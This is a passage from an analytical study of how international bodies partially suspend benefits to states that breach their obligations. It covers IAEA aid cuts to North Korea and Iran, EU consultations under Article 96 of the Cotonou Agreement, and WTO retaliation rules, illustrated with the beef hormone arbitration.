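North Korea immediately declared that it would no longer guarantee the continuity of safeguards and would ask the only two inspectors in the country to leave, as Whitaker (1994) reported in *UN nuclear agency takes first crack at N Korea*. Three days later it withdrew from the Agency. It gave the "sanctions" of 10 June as the reason in its diplomatic note, which the IAEA circulated in *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994).

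The Statute has no notice period for withdrawal, so North Korea could leave at once. When it left, it also gave up the medical aid, because only members may request assistance. The Agency maintained that the safeguards agreement remained in force because it was a separate treaty.

North Korea carried out only part of its threat. After former US president Jimmy Carter met the country's leader, inspectors were able to stay at the main nuclear site, but in July North Korea refused them access to its fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store. In September it offered wider access, which its representative attributed to progress in talks with the United States.

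### Iran, 2007

The Security Council imposed the cut to Iran's assistance in Resolution 1737, which it adopted on 23 December 2006 after Iran had continued to enrich uranium. The resolution was binding on all UN members. It limited the Agency's technical cooperation with Iran to food, agricultural, medical, safety and other humanitarian purposes, plus certain work on light-water reactors, the common type of power reactor that the resolution exempted.

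The Agency's staff, the Secretariat, then had to apply that sentence to 55 projects. The IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) describes how it screened them. The Secretariat first excluded any help related to uranium enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water or systems for delivering nuclear weapons, then checked whether the rest served a permitted purpose. "Safety" meant activities that might directly protect people and the environment from radiation, and "humanitarian" covered basic human needs and welfare. If a project mixed permitted and forbidden purposes, the Secretariat would judge each activity separately when it was requested.

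| | National projects | Regional projects | Interregional projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 11 | 20 | 2 | 33 |
| Screen case by case | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Stop | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 34 | 6 | 55 |

The Secretariat approved projects on cancer treatment, foot-and-mouth disease and groundwater around Tehran. It also approved help starting up the Bushehr nuclear power plant, because the help concerned safety. The ten projects it stopped included planning for future nuclear power, the use of radiation to make cable and wire, and a regional scheme that helped governments design better aid projects. The Secretariat could stop a project for lacking a permitted purpose, even if the project posed no obvious danger.

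Case-by-case screening made it possible to block part of a project and allow the rest. For example, Iran could take part in a regional network on nuclear safety, except in activities on plants that use heavy water. In a project on plastics and other materials, the Secretariat ruled out composites that could also have military uses.

The Secretariat put the ten projects on hold before the Board acted, along with three fellowships, one training place and fifteen purchases and shipments. The Board approved the plan by consensus on 8 March 2007, eleven weeks after the Council's resolution. DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007) reports that developing countries feared a precedent for political interference in their own aid but supported the cuts on the Director General's recommendation. Some accounts give a larger cut because they count differently. UN News's *In nuclear dispute with Iran, UN atomic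 watchdog suspends 22 technical aid projects* added the 12 screened projects to the ten that had stopped.

The Council had supplied much of what Article XII.C lacks by defining which assistance could continue and allowing the cuts to be reversed if Iran complied with the resolution. The *EU Statement on IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei's Report on Technical Cooperation* (2007) also asked the Secretariat to report on the assistance at every Board meeting while the restrictions lasted.

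Iran stayed in the Agency. Its ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said that none of the affected projects was related to enrichment, which would continue as planned. Two weeks before the vote, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) had reported that Iran was installing more enrichment machines and continuing to build a heavy-water reactor. In January Iran had also objected to 38 inspectors it had previously accepted. The objection may have been retaliation for resolution 1737, but the resolution also contained trade and financial restrictions, so the loss of assistance was at most part of the reason.

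### Whether the Board has ever demanded materials back

The Board seems never to have called for the return of materials or equipment under Article XII.C. The Agency's account of the June 1994 resolution on North Korea mentions the suspension of assistance but no call for return. In Iran's case, the Secretariat withheld items it had not yet delivered and let Iran keep what it already had.

The Board's power to call for the return of equipment would be hard to use. By the time the Board invokes it, the recipient has already refused one request to correct its conduct and has little reason to send the equipment back. Much technical assistance also consists of training and advice, which a recipient cannot return. Stopping a shipment would be easier, because a supplier can do that without the recipient's help.

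Even suspension under Article XII.C is rare. When the Board approved the cuts to Iran's aid in 2007, DW counted only two other countries that had lost nuclear aid over suspected weapons work, North Korea and Iraq. The IAEA recorded that Iraq's technical cooperation had stopped because of the sanctions the Security Council imposed in August 1990. The Board did not find Iraq in non-compliance until 1991. Of the three states, then, only North Korea lost its assistance because the Board itself decided to suspend it.

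### Iran's record up to 2026

Iran and the Agency agreed in August 2007 on a plan to settle open questions about Iran's nuclear programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), they essentially resolved most of these questions, but those about possible military work remained for several years. The Agency issued its final assessment in December 2015, the same year Iran concluded a nuclear deal with the major powers.

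On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. A year later it passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's stock of enriched uranium and access to nuclear sites. Iran dismissed the resolution as politicised, its state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative* (2026).

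According to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026), the Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Iran blamed the standoff on the United States and Israel and their wars against it.

In Iran's case, almost 15 months passed between the Board's finding of non-compliance and its report to the Security Council. Article XII.C makes the report compulsory but sets no deadline, so in practice the Board can treat the finding and the report as separate steps. It took both on the same day in North Korea's case. By September 2026, the snapback of UN sanctions had already restored the Council's earlier limits on assistance to Iran, so the Board could have cut only the humanitarian, safety and reactor projects that those limits exempt.

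### How much leverage the assistance gave

An IAEA source told Reuters in 1994 that North Korea received about $250,000 a year in technical aid. With the discount factor used earlier, 0.9 a year, the present value of losing all of it would be about $774,000 for a four-year loss and about $2.25 million for a permanent one. The actual loss was smaller because medical aid was exempt.

The sanctions that Western governments were discussing that week would have hurt North Korea far more than losing the Agency's aid. One option was to stop remittances from North Koreans living in Japan. Whitaker put these at between $400 million and $1 billion a year, which is at least 1,600 times the value of the aid.

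The weapons programme was also worth much more to North Korea than the aid. According to the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, spent fuel from its working reactor contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs, and plants under construction could have provided enough for as many as 30 more each year. Much larger benefits persuaded North Korea to accept an agreement in October 1994, four months after it had given up the Agency's aid. The United States promised to help replace the North's reactors with two light-water reactors, and offered security assurances and diplomatic and economic ties.

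The suspension probably mattered more as a public condemnation and a test of support than as a loss of aid. North Korea reacted strongly, but it complained in its note of injured sovereignty and dignity, not of lost equipment, and it had announced its withdrawal from the NPT a year before anyone cut its aid. Diplomats told Whitaker that the vote was significant because China, North Korea's closest ally, had not voted in its favour.

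For Iran, the weakness came partly from the programme's own rules. The Agency may not help with anything that furthers a military purpose, so a weapons project is unlikely to need the assistance that the Agency can withdraw. Soltanieh had an obvious interest in playing down the cuts, but he was probably right that they would not slow enrichment. The exemptions also protected many of the projects that ordinary Iranians would have missed most.

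The cuts could still be useful as a precaution even if Iran did not change course, because screening projects reduced the risk that the Secretariat's own training or equipment would contribute to sensitive work. The Agency can also reduce this risk without suspending assistance, by declining new requests. In November 2006, before the Council acted, it turned down Iran's request for help with the heavy-water reactor.

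The threat of losing technical assistance would probably have more influence on a state that values the programme and gains little from its violation, such as one whose regulator has neglected to declare some old material. But under Article XII.C, even a small cut requires a formal finding of non-compliance and a report to the Security Council. The Board has avoided that finding in cases such as South Korea's and Egypt's, so it has had little chance to learn whether the threat would work there.

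## Consultations and partial suspension under the Cotonou Agreement

The IAEA's Board has cut assistance so rarely that its record is a poor guide to whether formal talks help. The European Union has much more experience. Between 2000 and 2005 it opened consultations with ten countries under Article 96 of the Cotonou Agreement, and it took measures of some kind after every one.

The agreement gave the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) states easier access to the European market and development money, mainly through the European Development Fund (EDF), which ran in numbered rounds of several years. Article 9 names respect for human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law as "essential elements" of the partnership. The label has legal weight because it echoes the Vienna Convention's definition of a material breach. Good governance is a separate "fundamental element", and Article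 97 sets out a separate procedure for corruption.

*Evaluation of Coordination and Coherence in the Application of Article 96* (Laakso, Kivimäki and Seppänen, 2007) is the main study of how the EU used the clause. It traces the clause to the EU's earlier suspensions of cooperation with several ACP countries, including Sudan in 1990, without any formal procedure or legal basis. In 1995 the parties added a consultation clause, Article 366a, to the Lomé Convention, Cotonou's predecessor. That clause led to about two dozen cases.

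### From dialogue to appropriate measures

The Council of the EU's *Article 96* gives the clause as it stood after a revision in 2005. The steps are:

1. The parties hold a political dialogue under Article 8 and exhaust every option there.
2. If one party still considers that the other is failing to respect an essential element, it sends the relevant information to that party and to the Council of Ministers, a joint body of the EU and the ACP states. It also invites the other party to consultations.
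3. The consultations begin within 30 days of the invitation and last at most 120 days. They deal with what the government has done, or will do, to remedy the situation.
4. If the talks produce no solution that both sides accept, or if the government refuses to talk, the complaining party may take appropriate measures.
5. It must revoke the measures as soon as the reasons for them "no longer prevail".

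Appropriate measures must comply with international law and be proportional to the violation. The party choosing them must give priority to those that least disrupt the agreement, and suspension is a last resort.

A government therefore has at most 150 days between the invitation and the end of the talks. Before 2005, the limit for the talks alone was 60 days. The rest of the procedure is less exact. The clause has no scale of measures and no rule for what happens if a government ignores the first ones. It also doesn't require a formal finding like the IAEA Board's finding of non-compliance. One party only has to "consider" that the other has failed to meet its obligations, so in practice the EU has decided both whether a violation occurred and how to respond.

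In "cases of special urgency", a party may take measures at once, without dialogue or consultations. The violation must be exceptional, particularly serious and flagrant, and must require an immediate reaction. The party must immediately notify the other side and the joint Council of Ministers, and the government concerned can then demand consultations. A wrongly accused government would therefore get a hearing, but only after the measures had done some damage.

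Annex VII of the *Cotonou Agreement* (2000), added in the 2005 revision, requires the dialogue before consultations to be "systematic and formal". The parties may agree on benchmarks, defined as intermediate objectives with timeframes for meeting them. Except in urgent cases, the EU can go straight to consultations only if a government persistently breaks commitments from an earlier dialogue or fails to engage in good faith. The dialogue continues after the EU has taken measures, to help return relations to normal.

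Several of these rules seem to respond to problems in earlier cases. Guinea had complained that nobody told it that its earlier contacts with the EU counted as an Article 8 dialogue, and Laakso and colleagues say that its case played a key role in the new requirement. Under the annex, both sides should also aim for equal levels of representation. In the earlier cases of Zimbabwe and Guinea, the EU had sent more junior representatives than the government it was accusing.

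### Who decides, and by what vote

On the European side, the Commission proposes consultations and measures, and the member governments decide in the EU Council. In 1999, while the Lomé Convention was still in force, they adopted a voting rule that they later carried over to Cotonou. A qualified majority (a large weighted majority of the governments) can suspend cooperation in part, but full suspension requires unanimity.

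This rule makes the threat of partial suspension more credible than the threat of full suspension. A recipient with one loyal ally among the EU governments could expect never to face full suspension, but that ally could not block a partial one. In practice the ally had more influence, because the governments decided even partial suspensions by consensus. The Commission rarely made a proposal without knowing that the governments would support it. Up to 2007 they had rejected only one, in 2004, when the Commission wanted to open consultations with Côte d'Ivoire. The country was close to civil war, thousands of EU citizens lived there, and the governments thought they would have more influence on the peace process if they kept relations as normal as possible.

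Governments sometimes joined a consensus despite disagreeing with it. France opposed using Article 96 against Zimbabwe, but in 1998 it had agreed with Britain that each would respect the other's Africa policy, so it left the matter largely to the British. Such disagreements tended to resurface when governments had to carry out what they had approved.

### What the EU cut and what it kept

The EU usually withheld money that it had not yet committed or that would have gone through the government. It let existing projects, humanitarian aid and trade preferences continue.

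The EU delayed Fiji's allocation from the ninth European Development Fund (EDF) and any new programmes under earlier rounds. In Zimbabwe, it stopped budget support (money paid directly into the government's treasury) and did not sign the country's ninth EDF programme. It redirected aid to health, other social services and civil society groups, and continued relief. It withheld €65 million of ninth EDF money from Guinea. Guinea-Bissau lost no aid, but the continuation and increase of its aid depended on the government's progress.

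These choices followed the instruction to disrupt the agreement as little as possible, and they spared people who had no part in the violation. They also limited the pressure on the governments. Aid from all sources was only 2.1 percent of Fiji's national product, and Europe supplied about a sixth of that aid when consultations began. Exports were 44.5 percent of national product, and Fiji kept its special access to the European sugar market throughout. In Guinea, the €65 million was what remained of an original €220 million. The government had been able to use only about a third of its previous allocation, so it probably would not have spent some of the money it lost. Laakso and colleagues wonder whether trade sanctions would have changed the government's attitude. They might have, but they would also have hurt Guinean exporters who had nothing to do with the elections.

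Carve-outs did not always earn the EU much credit. Zimbabwe's government tried to channel relief through its own structures so that people would see it as government help. According to the evaluation, most Zimbabweans believed that the sanctions had reduced aid. The government also blamed the sanctions for the country's economic troubles.

The scheme also had a gap, because a decision under Article 96 covered only the aid that the EU gave jointly and left member states free to decide on their own aid. A government that lost one European donor could therefore turn to another. In 2003, for example, France increased its aid to Guinea, as part of a general rise in its foreign aid, while the EU was reducing its support.

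### Fiji and Guinea-Bissau: two coups

On 19 May 2000 a military unit and a group of civilians attempted to take over Fiji, claiming that ethnic Indians were about to dominate its politics. They took ministers and members of parliament hostage but never gained control of the country. The EU asked the interim government for consultations on 4 August, and the two sides met on 19 October. It helped that the interim foreign minister, Kaliopate Tavola, was a former ambassador to the European Community whom the EU trusted. (Another chapter of the same evaluation has the EU refusing to deal with the interim government, but the case study gives the names and dates.)

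The EU Council concluded the consultations on 9 April 2001, almost 11 months after the coup. It made new money conditional on free and fair elections and the appointment of a legitimate government. Fiji held the elections, and on 27 November the Council began to restore cooperation in stages.

The other condition took longer to meet. Fiji's constitution entitled every party with more than a tenth of the vote to seats in the cabinet, and the Labour Party, which most Indian Fijians supported, had not received its share. The EU withheld full cooperation until Labour declared that it did not want the seats on offer. The EU then agreed to resume cooperation on 11 November 2003 and lifted its last conditions on 6 February 2004. Australia and the United States had dropped theirs the year before.

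The EU's demand for new elections was practical but not clearly lawful. Fiji already had a parliament, elected in 1999, and the hostage-takers had released its members. By insisting that this parliament return to work, the EU would have shown future plotters that a coup achieves nothing.

In Guinea-Bissau, the army removed President Kumba Yala on 14 September 2003. Yala had dismissed parliament the year before and refused to hold elections, and public employees had gone unpaid for a year. The coup was widely condemned, but few people regretted his removal. Political parties, churches and civil society groups negotiated a transition charter with the soldiers within days, and a delegation of West African states persuaded Yala to resign.

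The EU waited until the transitional government had a plan of its own before opening consultations, which began in Brussels on 19 January 2004. Mbangu (2005), in *Recent Cases of Article 96 Consultations*, lists four commitments that the government made there:

- to confirm the transition programme, especially the legislative elections;
- to manage public money better;
- to re-establish an independent justice system;
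- to restore civilian control of the armed forces.

The EU continued all its aid to Guinea-Bissau, added more for the transition and checked progress every month. The Netherlands also gave €1.8 million to a trust fund for the transition, Sweden €1 million and France €500,000. Portugal's own aid rose from €7.3 million in 2003 to €10.9 million in 2005. Guinea-Bissau held legislative elections on schedule in March 2004 and a presidential election in 2005 that EU observers judged well organised. The EU normalised relations on 11 October 2005.

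Mbangu credits the government's cooperative attitude, the uninterrupted aid and the involvement of neighbouring states. The case is good evidence that consultations can support a transition, but weak evidence about partial suspension because the EU did not suspend anything.

### Zimbabwe and Guinea: two governments that stayed

Zimbabwe's case differed from the start because the government whose conduct was in question intended to remain in power. After voters rejected its draft constitution in 2000, it began seizing white farmers' land, and its supporters intimidated the opposition. In February 2001 the EU asked for a dialogue under Article 8, and the two sides spent weeks trying to agree on an agenda. The EU wanted an end to political violence, access for election observers, protection for the press, and respect for the courts, including an end to illegal land occupations.

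By October the EU had given up on the dialogue and moved to Article 96. The Commission thought it "hardly realistic to expect an early reversal of present policies". The EU was in a hurry because a presidential election was due in early 2002 and it still hoped to influence it. On 28 January it threatened sanctions if Zimbabwe obstructed its observers or the international press, if attacks on the opposition got worse, or if the election proved unfair. Zimbabwe invited observers but refused those of certain nationalities, and the head of the EU mission, Pierre Schori, had to leave within a week of arriving. The Council concluded the consultations on 18 February 2002. The Commission had its proposal for sanctions ready a week earlier, so it seems unlikely that the final days of talks were meant to settle anything.

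Besides cutting aid, the EU banned arms sales, froze the assets of senior officials and barred them from travelling to Europe. It imposed these "smart sanctions" under its common foreign policy, outside the Cotonou Agreement, but both sides usually spoke of them and the aid cuts as one package. The EU renewed the measures every year, and by the time of the evaluation the travel ban covered 127 people. In 2003 it drew up benchmarks for lifting the measures and sent them to the government, but did not publish them, so nobody could discuss them openly with Zimbabwe's neighbours or its civil society. Some northern European governments felt they could not soften their position without losing credibility. The EU let its appropriate measures lapse only in November 2014, more than 12 years after adopting them.

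The political situation in Guinea had been deteriorating for longer. An opposition leader went to prison after contesting the 1998 presidential election. In November 2001 a referendum abolished the limit of two presidential terms, with 98.4 percent in favour. Official turnout was 87 percent, although observers had seen hardly any voters. The EU sent letters, envoys and a fact-finding mission, with little effect.

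At a committee meeting in June 2003, Germany refused to approve Guinea's programme under the ninth EDF. The committee had no legal power to stop a country's aid, so the EU had to find a legal basis for what had already happened, and in August the Commission proposed using Article 96. Guinea's aid was therefore cut before the consultations, reversing the usual order. Laakso and colleagues warn that this precedent would let any single member state push the EU into consultations with any ACP country.

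The EU Council approved consultations with Guinea in March 2004. Guinea's government failed to appear at the first meeting, on 15 April, and came in July, when most senior EU officials were on holiday. The EU pressed for competitive elections and private radio stations. In 2007 the measures were still in force. By then opposition parties could operate between elections, though not always during them, and private radio stations were starting up very slowly.

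| | Fiji | Guinea-Bissau | Zimbabwe | Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Coup, May 2000 | Coup, September 2003 | Political violence, land seizures, pressure on press and courts | Flawed elections, end of presidential term limits |
| Commitments or demands | Fair elections, legitimate government | Elections, public finances, courts, civilian control of the army | End to violence, observers, free press, independent courts | Competitive elections, private radio |
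| Measures | New programmes delayed | Aid continued and increased, with monthly checks | Budget support stopped, aid redirected, sanctions on officials | €65 million withheld |
| Consultations opened | October 2000 | January 2004 | Decision to seek them in October 2001 | July 2004, after a failed meeting in April |
| Measures ended | February 2004 | October 2005 | November 2014 | Still in force in early 2007 |
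| Result | Elections in 2001 | Elections in 2004 and 2005 | No improvement by 2007 | Slight improvement by 2007 |

### What the evaluation could and could not establish

The evaluation departments of several EU governments, led by the Dutch foreign ministry, commissioned the 2007 study. They wanted to know whether the EU's institutions and member states acted together, and whether aid policy and foreign policy were consistent. These questions were narrower than whether Article 96 works.

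Laakso and colleagues compared all the consultation cases with a dataset of 55 ACP countries over six years, or 330 country-years. They then reviewed the ten cases using documents and interviews, and sent teams to Fiji, Zimbabwe, Guinea-Bissau and Guinea.

On all six of the evaluators' indicators, the EU was more likely to open consultations when a country had got worse since the previous year. A country's absolute level mattered much less, and only authoritarianism was even weakly linked to consultations. The EU was thus patient with governments that had always been repressive. The finding is fragile for cases without a coup, because data existed for only three of them, Haiti, Liberia and Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe's score for freedom of participation had improved and was better than the ACP average. Without Zimbabwe, the EU's behaviour would have looked consistent.

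The ten cases ended as follows.

| Country | Consultations | Trigger | Relations normal again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | 2000 | Coup | 2004 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2001 | Coup | 2002 |
| Central African Republic | 2003 | Coup | 2005 |
| Guinea-Bissau | 2003 | Coup | 2005 |
| Mauritania | 2005 | Coup | Not by early 2007 |
| Haiti | 2000 | Flawed elections | 2005 |
| Liberia | 2001 | Rights abuses, corruption | 2006 |
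| Zimbabwe | 2002 | Rights abuses, rule of law | Not by early 2007 |
| Togo | 2004 | Rights abuses, undemocratic rule | Not by early 2007 |
| Guinea | 2004 | Undemocratic rule | Not by early 2007 |

Relations had returned to normal in four of the five coup cases, after one to four years, and in two of the other five, after about five years each. Ten cases are too few for a precise comparison, and the EU had opened consultations with Mauritania and Togo only recently, but relations fairly clearly recovered more often and sooner after coups.

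It is unclear whether consultations caused any of these recoveries. The evaluation has no comparison group of similar countries where the EU held no consultations, and coup governments often hold elections anyway. The evaluators state that their analysis cannot demonstrate a causal link in Fiji. They also had to rely on interviews with officials, who tended to remember supporting the procedure where it succeeded and doubting it where it failed.

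"Normal relations" is also a generous measure of success. Côte d'Ivoire's relations with the EU were normal in 2002, and within two years the country had been through a civil war and serious human rights violations. Laakso and colleagues hoped that Fiji's 2006 election might begin a more stable period, but the army overthrew the new government that December, before the evaluation was published.

The EU's choice of cases may also make the procedure look more effective than it is, since a procedure used mainly with willing partners will have a good record even if it contributes little. After Zimbabwe, the EU did not open another consultation for 20 months, and when it started again it mostly picked governments that wanted to talk. Guinea-Bissau, Togo and Mauritania all took the initiative themselves. The EU had suspended cooperation with Togo ten years earlier, and Togo's government volunteered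 for Article 96 consultations to restart a serious dialogue.

Even so, the evaluators' advice seems sound to me. They recommended that the EU plan how to end sanctions, including in the worst case, before it opens consultations, and that it hold new talks if it decides to extend them. They also advised against opening consultations with an uncooperative government unless all the member states had already committed to following the measures in their own aid. In Zimbabwe and Guinea, the EU did neither.

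### Why coups were easier

There is usually little dispute about whether a coup has happened, whereas a slow decline in democracy has no obvious point at which a country breaches the agreement. A coup also attracts the world's attention, so inaction would look deliberate. And the new rulers usually want something the EU can give them. An invitation to Brussels is a form of recognition, which is valuable to people who recently took power by force.

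Another reason is how much the EU asked each government to give up. It asked Guinea-Bissau's transitional government to hold elections and hand over power, which that government already planned to do. It asked Zimbabwe's and Guinea's presidents to hold elections that they might lose. In the terms of the earlier model, the presidents gained from the violation by staying in office, and no plausible cut in aid would have matched that gain. A longer consultation phase would not have changed this. Hadewych Hazelzet, whose 2005 study the evaluators draw on, found that donors are most likely to withhold aid where doing so is least likely to influence the government.

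Neighbouring states influenced each dispute. West African states helped to remove Yala and later persuaded the electoral commission to accept the results of the 2004 vote. Southern African states would not put pressure on Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's president, whom many in Africa regarded as a liberation hero. The EU tried and failed to win their support, and the dispute later damaged its relations with Africa as a whole. The EU had to move one meeting with southern African ministers from Copenhagen to Maputo because of its own travel ban.

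Relying on coups as a trigger means that the response comes late. The Central African Republic, Guinea-Bissau and Mauritania all had poor records before their coups. The EU had criticised them and kept talking to them, but it opened consultations only after the coups. Even then, the first meeting took place five months after the coup in Fiji and four months after the one in Guinea-Bissau. In Fiji, the Commonwealth, an association made up mostly of former British territories, had acted well before the EU did.

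### The complaint that the process was one-sided

Either side could invoke Article 96, but up to 2007 only the EU had done so. Mbangu reports that some ACP countries saw the procedure as a trial that ended with the EU imposing measures on its own authority. The record up to then at least partly supports this view, since every consultation had ended in measures, although those for Guinea-Bissau were mostly help.

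In the 2005 revision, the ACP states asked that the decision to open consultations be made jointly. The EU refused, arguing that this would defeat the article's purpose, and offered the more formal dialogue in Annex VII instead. I think the EU was right to refuse, because a joint decision would have let a government's allies block any inquiry into its conduct. But the offer did not address the real complaint, which was that the EU itself judged whether a violation had occurred. It could have let someone else make that judgment and kept the power to cut its own aid. Zimbabwe sought roughly this arrangement when it tried to take its dispute to the joint Council of Ministers under Article 98, though it would have had many allies there.

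The other complaint was that the EU treated similar cases differently. The European Parliament asked for consultations with Ethiopia over abuses after the country's elections, but did not get them. Members of the Parliament also named Angola, Rwanda and Eritrea as countries that the EU had condemned without using Article 96. Zimbabwean observers accused the EU of double standards, and some member states thought the accusation had some merit.

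Officials in the Commission's development department answered that the inconsistency was deliberate. They saw no reason to start a public confrontation that was unlikely to help, and preferred to adjust aid to support whatever was going well. In a country at war, where only humanitarian aid was left, there was little to withhold anyway. Foreign policy officials found the inconsistency frustrating because they were supposed to apply the same human rights standards everywhere.

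Hazelzet compared the EU's reactions to almost 500 cases of human rights violations between 1989 and 2000, and found that the severity of the violations explained the reactions better than trade, strategy or colonial ties did. The EU did sanction former colonies, but it imposed the mildest sanctions on France's former colonies and most often sanctioned those of the smaller member states, apparently because no one defended them in the Council.

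Laakso and colleagues conclude that the EU had no general double standard. The EU was fairly consistent if the standard is a sudden change for the worse. But an ACP government reading Article 9 might reasonably assume that the standard is the essential elements themselves. By that standard the EU was less consistent, because a regime that had always ignored the essential elements was safer than one that had only recently begun to ignore them.

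### The Samoa Agreement

The parties signed the Cotonou Agreement's successor, the Samoa Agreement, in Samoa on 15 November 2023. They had agreed on most of the text by April 2021, according to European Sources Online, and the agreement began to apply provisionally in January 2024. Article 9 still covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the procedure for breaches has moved to Article 101.

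Under the new article, as under Cotonou, the parties use dialogue to settle their differences before either resorts to consultations. They hold this "partnership dialogue" regularly, at whatever national or regional level suits the issue. Under Cotonou, the EU and its partners had often disagreed about whether a dialogue was taking place at all.

Any consultations under Article 101 have attracted little publicity so far, though there have been plenty of occasions for them. Guinea-Bissau, the success story of the earlier system, had another coup on 26 November 2025. Soldiers under General Horta N'Tam seized power just before the results of a general election were due. The European Parliament's *Grave political situation in Guinea-Bissau after the coup of 26 November* (2025) notes that the main opposition party had not been allowed to stand. Parliament's official summary, *Resolution on the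 grave political situation in Guinea-Bissau after the coup* (2025), reports that the general's links to the outgoing president led to serious allegations that the coup was staged. Parliament passed the resolution by 535 votes to none, with 42 abstentions.

If the allegations are true, this case is harder than the one in 2003, because the soldiers would have acted to keep a government's circle in power and would have much less reason to give it up. Guinea-Bissau was one of six countries in political transition with which the African Union arranged talks in February 2026, according to Amani Africa's *Informal Consultation with Member States in Political Transition* (2026). The others were Burkina Faso, Madagascar, Mali, Niger and Sudan. The African Union had suspended all six from its activities over unconstitutional changes of government, which in Cotonou's early years had reliably led to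 an invitation to consultations in Brussels.

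## Choosing which benefits to cut and by how much

Under the Cotonou Agreement, the EU usually withheld new aid money and left trade benefits in place. Other providers have divided their benefits differently, and the division largely determines who loses them. There are five main ways to divide benefits.

| What the provider cuts | Example | Who bears the cost | How easily the recipient can replace the loss |
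|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A fifth less aid money this year | Whoever the recipient's government chooses | Easily, since any donor's money will fill the gap |
| A sector | Duties on a country's sugar | Firms and workers in the sector, and their customers abroad | Slowly, if factories depend on one market |
| A project | The ten IAEA projects stopped in Iran | The institutes that run the project | With difficulty if the project is specialised |
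| A user group | Support for a government but not for charities | The named group | Easily, if it can take what the others receive |
| New supply only | No new contracts or shipments | Future users | Gradually, because existing stock buys time |

A quantity cut is the easiest to write into a treaty because the provider can cut by any percentage. But the recipient's government then decides who gets what remains, and it will probably protect its army and its supporters first. A sector cut removes that choice, but most of the people it hurts had no part in the breach, and some live on the provider's side. For example, if the EU charged new duties on Israeli goods, European importers would pay them and consumers would indirectly bear some of the cost, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission proposes sanctions against Israel, hopes to end Gaza war*.

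A project cut can be very small. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed to exclude Israeli companies and institutes from one part of the EU's research programme, the Accelerator of the European Innovation Council. Even this proposal did not win enough votes. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes partial suspension of trade agreement*, Germany, Italy, Hungary, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic reportedly opposed it.

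Two months later the Commission combined the last two methods. It suspended about €6 million a year in future support to Israel and about €14 million in cooperation with Israeli authorities. It spared about €10.2 million for civil society, €20 million for the Yad Vashem Holocaust memorial and €5 million a year for peace-building, so it exempted more money than it suspended. The Commission had already committed €4.3 million of the €14 million in contracts, but Agence Europe reported that it could suspend those too because they contained suspension clauses. Without such clauses, a provider may have to break its own contracts to stop existing supply.

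### Harm to others: the WTO's rule of equivalence

After choosing which benefits to cut, a provider must decide how much to cut them. The cut can be proportionate to the harm the breach did to other parties or to the gravity of the breach. These two measures may lead to similar cuts when a state illegally blocks imports of its neighbour's beef. They lead to very different cuts when a government bans its main opposition party, which is a grave act but may not harm its trading partners.

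The WTO bases the size of a suspension on the harm done. Its members make one another trade promises, called concessions, such as a maximum duty on cheese. If a member loses a case and does not comply within a reasonable time, Article 22 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules lets the winning member ask to suspend concessions it has made to the loser. The level of suspension must be "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", meaning the harm to the winning member.

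The injured member must look for something to suspend in a set order:

1. It starts in the same sector as the violation.
2. If that is not practicable or effective, it may turn to another sector under the same agreement.
3. If that is not practicable or effective either, and the circumstances are serious enough, it may suspend obligations under a different WTO agreement.

All goods count as one sector, so a member that has lost beef sales can suspend benefits on cheese or motorcycles without first targeting beef. Services are divided into eleven sectors.

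This order helps keep a dispute from spreading, but a small country may have no useful benefits to cut in the area of the breach. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling services. Restricting American services in return would mainly have hurt Antiguans. In 2007 arbitrators let the country suspend its protection of American intellectual property instead, up to a value of $21 million a year, although it had asked for $3.44 billion.

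The member facing the cut can object to the amount, or argue that the injured member ignored the order of sectors. The original panel, if available, then arbitrates, and must finish within 60 days of the end of the reasonable period. Nobody may suspend benefits during the arbitration. The arbitrators decide whether the level is equivalent to the injury, but may not examine the nature of the concessions that the injured member has chosen to suspend. Their decision is final, and the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, must then authorise a cut that matches it unless the body decides by consensus to refuse. The member that asked for the cut can block that consensus alone.

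### The beef hormone arbitration

In 1989 the EU's predecessor, the European Community, banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada won a WTO case against the ban in 1998 because the Community had not based it on a proper risk assessment. The Community kept the ban past the compliance deadline of 13 May 1999. The United States then asked to suspend concessions worth $202 million a year, and Canada asked to suspend C$75 million a year.

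The arbitrators estimated how much beef and offal each country would have sold in Europe every year if the ban had ended on the deadline, and compared this with actual sales. A European quota limited how much high-quality beef the two countries could sell at a low duty, with or without the ban, so the arbitrators could not attribute all the missing trade to the ban. In July 1999 they set the annual injury at $116.8 million for the United States, 58 percent of what it had claimed, and C$11.3 million for Canada, 15 percent of what it had claimed.

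The United States chose European products whose imports were worth about that much, including Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard, and charged duties of 100 percent on them. At that rate most of the trade would stop, so Europe's lost sales would roughly offset lost sales of American beef. This restored a balance only between governments. American ranchers received no money, and French cheesemakers lost sales because of a ban unrelated to cheese.

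Europe kept its ban in place after the United States had lifted its duties. In 2009 the two sides agreed that Europe would open a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle and that the United States would withdraw its duties in stages.

### Why equivalence need not deter

The $116.8 million was less than a tenth of one percent of what the EU sold to the United States each year, and hormone-treated beef was very unpopular with European consumers, so accepting the cut was easier than complying. A cut equal to the victim's loss stops a violation only if the violator gains less than the victim loses. If a government gains 80 a year by breaking a rule while others lose 50, it still keeps 30 a year after an equivalent cut. The deterrence formula given earlier would base the cut on the 80 gained.

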